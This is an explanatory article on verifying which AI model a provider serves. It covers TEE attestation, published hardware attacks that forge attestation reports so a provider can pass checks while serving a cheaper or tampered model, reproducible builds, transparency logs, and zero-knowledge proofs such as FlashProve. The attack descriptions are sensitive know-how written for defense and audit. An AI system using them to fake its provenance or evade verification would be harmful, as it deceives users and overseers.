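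Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 50 million. If one matrix holds the model's weights and the trusted execution environment has a correct copy of them, a GPU that used other weights would return a product that fails the check.

Earlier systems used this method for the multiplications and did all other calculations in the TEE. This works badly for language models because of attention, the step that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Its intermediate results grow with the square of the prompt's length, and these systems have to move them back and forth between the GPU and the TEE. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeriAttn, which runs nearly all of the attention calculation on the GPU. The TEE prepares the data and checks the results. During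 long answers, it also computes part of the attention when the stored results for earlier tokens no longer fit on the GPU.

In tests with TDX on models of 3 to 14 billion weights, VeriAttn produced the first token of its answer to a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than the earlier method, and 3.1 to 5.2 times sooner than when the TEE did everything. For answers of 10,000 tokens, it generated each token 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than the earlier method. These comparisons are with other protected systems, so a provider that now uses its GPUs without any checks would still lose speed by switching to VeriAttn.

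VeriAttn must tolerate rounding differences while still detecting quantized weights, as must an auditor who re-runs a computation. It is not designed to hide prompts from the provider. That may be acceptable to a user who only wants to know which model is answering, but probably not to a hospital.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for phones and other devices in which the TEE checks a few randomly chosen layers of the model for a watermark. The system protects device makers against resellers who install a different model. It would not help users of a hosted model, because it assumes that the operating system can be trusted, and the provider controls it.

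### The chip maker and its keys

If a model runs on an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, the user has to trust both chip makers, and a government could try to obtain their keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship. An authority could then order them to hand over the keys of particular machines. The writer admits that this is speculative. To change a user's answers, the authority would also need control of the server or the network in front of it, which it could get by ordering the cloud company to provide it.

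### How researchers forged reports

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks in which attackers with physical access to a server needed no help from the chip maker.

WireTap became public on 30 September 2025. According to the Ritual employee's post, obtaining a key that could forge SGX reports took less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes. Battering RAM was published at about the same time. KU Leuven says its researchers built the attack device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive information from protected servers. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

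*TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, extended the threat to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Its researchers, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), again spent less than $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had priced at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them pass the GPU check while running unprotected programs, including a front end for a language model. A dishonest provider could do the same to attest the promised model and serve a cheaper one.

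Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

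The makers' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs precisely so that customers don't have to trust the operator. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access as outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes in December 2025.

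DDRop, published in September 2026, was the first attack to interfere with DDR5 memory rather than only read from it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the parts at $159. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else through software. The researchers started their own virtual machine on a TDX server and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report with the false measurement. This defeats the check on the server program. It also makes the weight hash unreliable, because a false program can report any hash.

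Two other attacks, both from ETH Zurich, forged AMD's reports without anyone opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers the first, disclosed in April 2026, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents the second. Mior requires control of the server's start-up software and of the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, as well as a device such as a graphics card. A provider that runs its own servers has all of these. The researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. They ran the attack on one recent AMD chip and consider two older generations potentially affected.

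AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand an operator who controls this software, so it can't call Mior out of scope. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers a further update in December. Customers depend on the server maker to release the update and on the provider to install it.

### When the suspect owns the data centre

Physical attacks matter less if the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, because only the cloud company's staff can then get at the hardware. The cloud company has little to gain from helping a customer cheat, and a lot of business to lose. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres.

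However, a standard Intel or AMD report does not show where the machine is. The post's writer points out that Google publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines, and that anyone could run it on their own TDX machine. The resulting report would look just like one from Google's data centre. A provider could therefore claim to rent from Google while running tampered machines of its own.

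Several companies are working on this gap. Microsoft's Azure already adds its own signature to show that a machine is in its cloud. Intel's draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud project instead sends human witnesses to confirm who controls a machine, which would be hard to do for thousands of servers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors they know are in a secure place.

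None of this helps if the suspect is the data centre's owner, as when a developer serves a closed model from its own buildings. The owner can truthfully sign a statement that the machines belong to it and still tamper with them. With the TEE.fail attack, it might have to open only one server, because the extracted key can sign reports for software running on any other server. Intel's reports identify the individual processor, so customers who compared their reports might notice that one chip seemed to be serving all of them, but few customers are likely to compare reports.

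Attestation still makes it harder for such an owner to cheat. Instead of one employee changing a setting, swapping the model requires somebody to tamper with hardware or start-up software, and others may find out and talk. Attestation also protects customers from relays, from intruders who break in over the network and from employees who load the wrong file by mistake. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that it is a bad idea to try to remove all need to trust the operator. She sees the technology as useful because it makes it too expensive to force a company to disclose its customers' data.

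Users of an open model can reduce the risk by having several operators run the same computation. According to the post, a single honest operator is then enough to expose a different result. For a language model, this works only if the operators make the computation repeatable or the user allows for rounding differences. Users of a closed model usually do not have this option.

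## How can a user know what the attested software does?

Even when nobody has tampered with the hardware, an attestation gives the user only a hash of the server program. In the earlier example, the tax app relied on that program to hash the model's weights correctly. An attestation would be just as valid for a program that always reported 36, whatever weights it had loaded. Users therefore need to know that somebody has read the source code and that this code produced the attested program.

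*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces this gap to Sadeghi and Stüble, who pointed out in 2004 that a program's hash identifies the program but doesn't guarantee what it does. If the program is secret, users have to rely on its developer to tell them which hash is correct.

### Rebuilding the program from its source code

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into instructions for the processor, which are much harder to read. With a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the translation gets the same program, bit for bit.

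Suppose a provider publishes the source code of its server program. A researcher reads the version that the provider says it uses and builds it with the compiler and libraries that the provider lists. She then calculates the measurement that a TEE would report for the result. If it matches the one in the provider's attestation, the server is running the code she read. Other users can rely on her work if they trust her, but somebody has to repeat it for every release.

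Most ordinary builds would fail this test even if nobody had cheated. Some tools write the date and time into the program. Others pack files in whatever order the disk lists them, which changes the hash. In the toy hash from the first section, 12, 7, 30 and 5 gave 36, but 7, 12, 30 and 5 give 41. A different version of the compiler may also translate the same line of code into different instructions. Developers can prevent these mismatches by setting a fixed date, sorting the files and specifying the exact version of every tool. If they overlook one, the hashes differ, and the researcher has to compare the two programs in detail to learn whether the cause is a timestamp or something malicious.

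Software that serves AI models is especially hard to reproduce in full. It needs a GPU driver and libraries for the GPU's arithmetic, and the GPU runs its own firmware (software that the chip maker supplies with the chip). NVIDIA keeps the source code of the firmware and many of the libraries secret. A researcher can copy the compiled files into her build and confirm their hashes, but she can't read their source code. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how its servers compare the GPU's firmware and driver with "golden measurements" that NVIDIA supplies. Users of such a server still have to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

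An attestable build, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require identical results from repeated builds. Imamura explains that the build runs inside a protected environment such as a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't matter if a timestamp would differ the next time. However, the user must trust the hardware that ran the build as well as the hardware that runs the model.

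### When the compiler is the problem

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a limit to all such checks in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler could add a hidden password to the login program, even if that program's source code contained nothing suspicious. The compiler could also detect when it was compiling its own source code and pass the trick on to the new copy. Reading the source code of either program would then reveal nothing, because the backdoor would exist only in the compiled versions.

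A reproducible build doesn't detect this. Everyone who uses the compromised compiler gets the same compromised program, so all the hashes match.

David A. Wheeler later developed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles the same source code again. If the final result is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless both compilers contain the same trick. The check only works on a compiler that builds reproducibly.

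A provider that only wants to save money on chips is unlikely to corrupt a compiler, but a state might, because one corrupted compiler could affect many providers at once. Imamura concedes that a malicious compiler would defeat attestable builds too, and relies on outsiders being able to inspect the tools.

### Showing everyone the same software

Reproducible builds also don't stop a provider from treating one user differently. The provider could publish clean source code for researchers while sending one journalist's phone the hash of a different version and connecting the phone to a server running that version. The attestation would match the hash the phone expected.

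A transparency log makes this hard to do in secret. The provider has to add each release's hash to a public list before using the release, and nobody can remove entries from the list. The user's app accepts only servers whose measurement is on the list. The provider could still add the special version for the journalist, but researchers would see an entry they couldn't match to any known release.

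Many logs arrange the hashes in a tree so that apps don't have to download the whole list. Suppose a log contains four releases with the hashes 14, 41, 27 and 52. The log combines neighbouring hashes as the toy hash does, by adding twice the second number to the first and keeping the last two digits.

| Level | Hashes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 14, 41, 27, 52 | |
| Pairs | 96, 31 | 14 + 2 × 41 = 96; 27 + 2 × 52 = 131 |
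| Root | 58 | 96 + 2 × 31 = 158 |

The app needs to know only the root, 58. To prove that the third release is in the log, the provider sends the app two numbers, 52 and 96, called an inclusion proof. The app combines the release's hash, 27, with 52 to get 31, then combines 96 with 31 to get 58, which matches the root. If the provider sent the same numbers for an unlisted release with the hash 28, the result would be 60, which doesn't match. With this toy hash, the provider could cheat by sending 94 instead of 96, which brings the result back to 58, but a secure hash function would prevent this.

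Doubling the length of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million releases needs about 20.

The app must also confirm that its root is the same as everyone else's. A dishonest log operator could keep two lists and show one only to the journalist. Independent organisations can make this harder by comparing the roots they receive and checking that each new tree still contains all the old entries. For example, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, verifies the proofs from WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys.

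### What Apple, Meta and Google let outsiders check

All three companies run AI models for phone features on protected servers. They built these systems mainly to keep users' data private, so they didn't set out to prove which model answers.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Software images of every production build | A log of hashes for programs, weights and system prompts | Hashes of the server programs |
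| Who can examine the programs | Anyone, using the published images | Eligible researchers, who get the finished programs | Google and auditors it admits |
| Model weights | Not mentioned in Apple's 2026 expansion announcement | Measured and logged, but secret | Not mentioned in Google's description |

Apple makes the most software public. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes its promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The promise covers finished software images, which outsiders can hash and examine. They can learn more this way than from a hash alone, but examining an image is not the same as rebuilding it from source code. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out gaining more privileged access to a running server, for example by loading additional software. Without this restriction, a server could start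 with the listed software, pass the check and then switch to different software.

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would extend the system to Google's data centres. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware there, which should make it harder to add a tampered machine undetected. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

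Apple also gives researchers a virtual copy of a server for testing its software. A researcher at the security company Sentry used it to find a flaw in the program that sets up each server. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with full privileges during start-up and send the server's telemetry, including data about the model's work, to an outside machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. One of the checks that could have prevented the attack was an empty function in source code Apple had published. Publication let an outsider find the mistake, but until then users' phones would have accepted the flawed software because it was on Apple's list.

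Meta's system for WhatsApp reveals more about the model. Cloudflare keeps a log with a signed hash of every program, set of weights and system prompt. The user's phone checks the attestation of a front-end server, which checks the servers that run the models. Meta gives the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the weights and prompts secret. The log is not a hash tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly and show everyone the same one.

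Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them serious. Outsiders could not rebuild the software images from public sources. The reviewers advised Meta to publish source code wherever possible, even for programs that nobody could yet rebuild exactly. They also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. Meta's description allows delays, typically of up to 90 days, when an image contains security fixes that a supplier has not yet announced.

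A correct hash can mislead. In one of the serious issues, the servers read some settings after the chip had taken its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider could have used these settings to run other code inside the protected machine while the attestation stayed valid. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain. The servers that ran the models also did not check the GPU's attestation. According to Meta's current description, they now check it at start-up and shut down if the check fails.

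Before the system launched, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones open. A separate review, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), took 115 person-days. Heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings across the two reviews. In April 2026, Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as challenging, though Meta had made progress.

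Google lets outsiders check the least. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger of program hashes and says that experts will be able to inspect attestation evidence in future releases. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed selected parts of the system for Google and found that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify its programs. They were also unsure whether the ledger covered some packages of configuration settings. This could matter for model identity, because a setting often determines which weights a server loads.

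The user's phone also depends on Google to check the attestation. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and Google's key store uses the matching secret key only for servers that a central Google system has approved. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as a whole could approve a modified server. They consider this risk unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the models. Their report is from November 2025, and Trail of Bits lists a newer review of the system from September 2026, so Google may have closed some of the gaps.

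### From private servers to a known model

Of the three, only WhatsApp's system is documented as tying its answers to particular weights. Meta can't secretly load an unlisted model, because the servers check each set of weights against the log. Outsiders can also see when Meta registers a new model or system prompt. But nobody outside Meta can match a hash in the log to a model they know, or find out whether the model is any good.

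The log also allows more than one model at a time, because entries for weights remain valid for months. Meta could in principle send one person's requests to an older model that is still listed. WhatsApp makes this harder by hiding the user's identity and internet address before a server is chosen, so Meta can't easily pick out a particular person's requests. Apple and Google have the same goal, which the industry calls non-targetability. It was meant to protect private data, and it doesn't stop a company from switching everyone to a cheaper model.

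A provider of open models could offer stronger evidence because it has less to keep secret. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it could publish reproducible source code for its server program, log every release, and have the program include the weight hash in its attestation. A researcher could then rebuild the program, download the weights from DeepSeek and calculate the expected hash of each without relying on the provider. The researcher still couldn't inspect the closed parts of the GPU's software, and the hardware attacks described earlier would still be possible.

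### Certifying secret software and weights

Developers of closed models won't publish their weights, and many won't publish their server code either. Imamura proposes having a program inside a TEE examine the secret material and certify a property of it. Everyone can inspect this program, which he calls an attestable auditor, but only the program can read the secret material.

For software, the proposal adds a second certificate to the one from an attestable build. The auditor uses it to state that source code with the same hash passed a specified test, such as a search for common security flaws. When a server attests the built program's measurement, the user can follow the hashes from the running program back to the test result without seeing the code.

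Weights need no build, so one certificate is enough. Suppose a developer gives the auditor a secret model whose weight hash is 36. The auditor runs the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench and signs a statement that the model with hash 36 refused 98 of them. If an open-source server program later reports in its attestation that it has loaded weights with hash 36, the user knows that the tested weights are the ones on the server. The certificate would not cover an altered copy like the one at Prime Intellect.

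An audit certificate can show that the model is the one that passed the safety tests, which a bare hash cannot. But the certificate covers only the test that the auditor ran. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so users should decide in advance which test they require. A developer could also train a model to do well on a known set of prompts. Since the audit covers only the weight file, it doesn't show how the model behaves with the provider's system prompt.

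Because of attacks such as TEE.fail, Imamura recommends running the auditor at a neutral host, such as a large cloud company, rather than on the developer's hardware. If a security flaw later leads the chip maker to withdraw its trust in a version of the TEE, the developer has to repeat the audit on an updated machine.

Imamura has built only a small prototype, which runs inside an Intel SGX enclave and checks a Python script for syntax errors and security problems. He has not yet tried it on model weights, and doing so would require a protected GPU.

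## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

A provider can prove which model produced an answer, but so far only for short exchanges. The provider attaches a cryptographic proof to the answer, and the user can check it without the weights or a powerful machine. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released a program that does this for a model with 400 billion weights. Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run of the model over the same text.

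The user's software verifies such a proof by checking a calculation rather than a chip's signature, so the proof does not depend on a chip maker's keys. A developer that owns the data centre can forge an attestation by tampering with its processors, but tampering does not help it forge a proof.

### What a proof has to guarantee

The provider has to convince the user that it knows weights that match the commitment C, and that with these weights the model turns the input x into the output y. The user knows C, x and y, but only the provider knows the weights.

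Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. Completeness means that an honest provider can always prove a true statement, so nobody can accuse it falsely. Soundness protects the user because a provider has only a negligible chance of passing the check with a false statement, however it cheats. Zero knowledge protects the developer because the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

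Nobody can list everything a proof might reveal, so the usual way to show that it is zero-knowledge is to describe a simulator, a program that has never seen the weights but may choose the protocol's random values itself. If nobody can tell the simulator's output from a real proof, the real proof can't contain anything useful about the weights.

Recent systems mostly produce zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof. They are succinct, meaning that checking one takes much less work than repeating the computation. They are also non-interactive, so the provider can send the proof as a file without answering questions from each user.

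### Turning a model into whole numbers

Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so the provider first converts the model to whole numbers. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.5431 becomes 54 and an activation of 1.2 becomes 120. Their product is 6,480, now at a scale of 10,000. To get back to a scale of 100, the provider divides by 100 and rounds to 65, which stands for 0.65. The product of the original numbers is about 0.6517.

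The rounding needs a proof too. The provider supplies the result, 65, and the remainder, −20. It then proves that 6,480 = 65 × 100 − 20 and that the remainder lies between −50 and 49. Without the second condition, the provider could claim almost any result, such as 64 with a remainder of 80.

All of this happens modulo a prime number, so the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, for example, 122 becomes 21. Real systems choose the arithmetic so that the model's own numbers never wrap around by accident.

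### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of a model's work consists of long sums of products. The sum-check protocol lets a provider prove the total of such a sum to a user who does only a small part of the work. Suppose the provider claims to know the sum of

g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y

over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the right answer is 9. The calculations below are modulo 101.

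In round one, the provider adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as a variable X, which gives 7X + 1. The user sets X to 0 and then to 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9. The user then picks a random challenge, say 5. Since 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, the provider now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 36, a sum of two terms instead of four.

In round two, the provider sends g(5, Y), which is 10 + 16Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36. The user picks the challenge 7 and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 122, which is 21 modulo 101. The user then calculates g(5, 7) directly and gets 10 + 105 + 7 = 122. The results match, so the user accepts.

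The table compares this with a provider that claims the sum is 10 and chooses its messages to pass as many checks as possible.

| Step | Honest provider | Lying provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 9 | 10 |
| Message in round one | 7X + 1 | 8X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 36 | 41 |
| Message in round two | 10 + 16Y | 10 + 21Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 26 = 36 | 10 + 31 = 41 |
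| Value at the challenge 7 | 21 | 56 |
| The user's own value of g(5, 7) | 21, accept | 21, reject |

The lie isn't caught until the last line because the provider can always invent a message that fits its previous claim. But the invented message is a different straight line from the true one, and two different lines cross at no more than one point. The lines 7X + 1 and 8X + 1 cross at X = 0. If the user had happened to pick 0, the provider could have sent true messages from then on and passed. The chance of that is 1 in 101 in each round, so the probability that a lie goes undetected over the two rounds is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

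In general, for a sum with n variables, where no variable has a power higher than d, and a field of p numbers, the probability of missing a lie is at most

n × d / p

Real systems use fields so large that this probability is negligible. With 1,000 rounds, powers up to 3 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ numbers, it is less than 1 in 10³⁵. The savings grow with the number of variables. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the user only has to check 30 rounds and calculate one value of g.

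The provider must send its line before it learns the challenge. If it knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 63X + 24. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 111, which is 10 modulo 101, so the false claim would pass. At 5 the line gives 339, which is 36 modulo 101. That is the true value, so the provider could answer honestly from then on.

A non-interactive proof has no user to pick the challenges, so the provider derives each one from a hash of everything it has sent so far. It can't know a challenge before it settles on the message, but it can privately try many messages until one produces a challenge that lets a false claim pass. With arithmetic modulo 101, this would take around 50 attempts, which is another reason to use very large fields.

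### From one sum to a whole model

A single step in a model might multiply the weights 3 and 4 by the activations 5 and 6 and add the products, which gives 39. To apply the sum-check protocol, the provider draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line 3 + X has the values 3 and 4 at X = 0 and X = 1, and the line 5 + X has the values 5 and 6. The provider sends their product:

(3 + X)(5 + X) = 15 + 8X + X²

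The user checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 15 and 24, add up to 39. With a challenge of 2, the product is 35. To confirm this, the user needs only one value from each line at that point, 5 from the weights and 7 from the activations.

The value for the weights comes from the commitment. Proof systems use a kind of commitment that lets the provider prove the line's value at one point without revealing the weights. If the provider had secretly used a weight of 5 instead of 4, its line would have been 3 + 2X, which equals 7 at the challenge, and the provider could not have proved that value against the commitment.

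The activations are the results of the previous step in the model, so the provider must next prove that their line has the value 7. The proof works backwards like this from the output through all the layers to the input, which the user already has. The same method works for large matrices, with more variables. It resembles Freivalds' algorithm, but the user doesn't need to hold the matrices.

As described here, the protocol is sound but not zero-knowledge, because anyone can factor 15 + 8X + X² and recover the numbers 3 and 5. Zero-knowledge versions mix random numbers into the messages to hide the real values in a way that still lets the checks work.

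### Steps that are not sums

Some steps in a language model don't consist of additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Others set negative numbers to zero or pick the largest of several values. Writing these steps as polynomials would take a great deal of computation.

A lookup argument avoids this. The provider and the user agree on a table of every permitted input and its matching output. For a step that sets negative numbers to zero, the table would contain pairs such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (3, 3). With 8-bit inputs, the table needs only 256 rows. The provider then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

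One common way to do this is to encode each pair as a single number and pick a random r. If v runs over the pairs the provider used, t over the rows of the table, and mₜ counts how often the provider used row t, then

Σ 1/(r − v) = Σ mₜ/(r − t)

If the provider includes the invalid pair (−2, 2), the left side contains a fraction with no match on the right, so the two sides will almost certainly differ at a random r. Both sides are sums, so the provider can use sum-check to prove that they are equal.

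Comparisons work in a similar way. To prove that a token has the highest score, the provider shows that that token's score minus any other token's score is never negative.

### Two years of faster proofs

Proving an inference has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running it, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). At the workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how his group and others had narrowed the gap over the previous two years. His group's work includes ZKTorch (2025), which turns ordinary machine-learning models into steps that a provider can prove.

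The early systems had a narrow scope. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkLLM (2024) focused on particular components such as softmax, and zkGPT (2025) covered a single token. DeepProve is a competing system, so zkLLM's developers might describe their work more favorably.

DeepProve covers every token of an answer. It takes the finished text and proves that it is the model's correct output. This avoids proving the whole generation process, which would require either a much larger calculation or a computationally demanding model of the computer's memory. An auditor who re-runs a model uses the same shortcut.

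The published speeds in the table vary widely. DeepProve's figures are for small models. FlashProve is the system Anthropic released in November, and VerInf is an earlier open-source system that also produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per minute | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | Llama 3 8B | One processor core | 0.4 | – |
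| DeepProve | GPT-2 | – | 174 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | – | 86 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One DGX Spark | 1.2 | 17.7 hours on 20 cores |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 | About 6,600 | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, reports the preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token and notes that the preprint describes no experimental setup. DeepProve can also divide the work among several machines, which raises its speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

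FlashProve proved Llama 4 Maverick far more efficiently than VerInf did, but not all of the difference is due to better cryptography. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports a 5,500-fold improvement over earlier methods, which is roughly the ratio of FlashProve's speed to VerInf's. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, while FlashProve ran on an H100, a data-centre chip. Proof sizes are a better guide because they don't depend on the hardware. VerInf's proof for 1,000 tokens took up 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times as much as FlashProve's for 1,024.

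A start-up called Attestable entered the field on 11 August 2026 with $20 million from investors. It announced that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible and added, "We solved it." But according to noze, the company's technical post describes the results as alpha, measured on a single H100, with two temporary limits: a window of about 16,000 tokens, and matrix multiplications in whole numbers. If the window holds up in practice, Attestable can handle much longer texts than FlashProve.

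### How FlashProve works

Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

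The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. The commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. At FlashProve's current speed, a single H100 would need more than four years to prove that many. Each user downloads the commitment and its accompanying material once, about 6.5 megabytes in total.

When a request needs a proof, the provider runs the model on the text again and records the intermediate results of the multiplications, roundings and non-linear steps. It then proves that these results follow from the committed weights. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the provider can do this on separate hardware after sending the answer, so the proof doesn't delay the answer.

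Because of the delay, a user may act on a tampered answer before learning that its proof is missing, and nobody can take back information that has already leaked through an answer. If Prime Intellect's customers had been able to demand proof that their answers came from DeepSeek's weights, the intruder's copy could not have produced it. They would have learned this within minutes instead of after two days, but the first harmful answers would still have reached users.

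Three design choices account for much of the speed. The first concerns the structure of Llama 4 Maverick, which is a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, a router picks one of 128 groups of weights, called experts, for each token, and one further expert always runs. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights. FlashProve proves the work of these experts and also proves that the router picked the right ones, since a provider could otherwise send every token to whichever expert it preferred. The proof hides which experts ran.

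The 232 gigabytes of weights don't fit on one GPU, so FlashProve keeps them all in the server's RAM and sends them to the GPU in pieces. One H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough if the server has about 290 gigabytes of RAM.

FlashProve also proves requests in batches. A single proof takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes only about 223 seconds because the requests share some of the work on the weight commitment. This raises the speed from about 17 to 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that batches of 64 reached 123 tokens per second but ran unreliably on 80-gigabyte cards.

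Each proof takes up 18.78 megabytes, several thousand times as much as the text it covers. That is acceptable for an occasional check, but a company with 10,000 requests a day would have to download 188 gigabytes of proofs each day. Checking a proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so a company with many proofs would finish sooner by checking a separate proof on each thread.

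### What one FlashProve proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including those of the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt, and showed that it was the committed model's top-scoring choice.

孙 reports that the researchers also checked every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in proving time, which makes sense because the model has to process the whole window anyway. The proving speed was 39.1 checked reply tokens per second, or about 360 reply tokens per request. A user who wants to know whether the model wrote the entire answer needs a proof that covers every token, because a proof of one token would not reveal that somebody had replaced the rest of the text.

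Choosing the top-scoring token corresponds to a temperature of 0. Most chat services sample at random, so their answers often contain lower-scoring tokens, and the proofs in these tests would not cover such answers. In principle, a provider could prove a sampled answer by including the random numbers in the statement being proved, much as *DiFR* does with a shared seed. The user would then also need assurance that the provider had not picked a seed to get the answer it wanted.

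The limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious obstacle. A typical request on OpenRouter is almost six times that long, by the averages mentioned earlier. The tax app's question about the bicycle would fit if the system prompt is short, but a coding assistant's requests would not.

The model that answers can also differ from the model in the proof. The researchers started from a public 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick and converted it to whole numbers. A provider that serves the usual floating-point version will sometimes get a different token when two are almost tied, and then it cannot prove its answer even though the answer was honest. 孙 lists such differences in calculation among the system's limits. A provider could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to everyone, but users would have to accept a quantized model, and the provider should tell them so.

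FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, such as the number of layers and experts. Developers of closed models often keep the architecture secret too, so they would have to give up some confidentiality to use FlashProve.

### What the Lean proofs establish

杨 reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the work on FlashProve, including large parts of the code, the testing and the 114-page paper on the protocol. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

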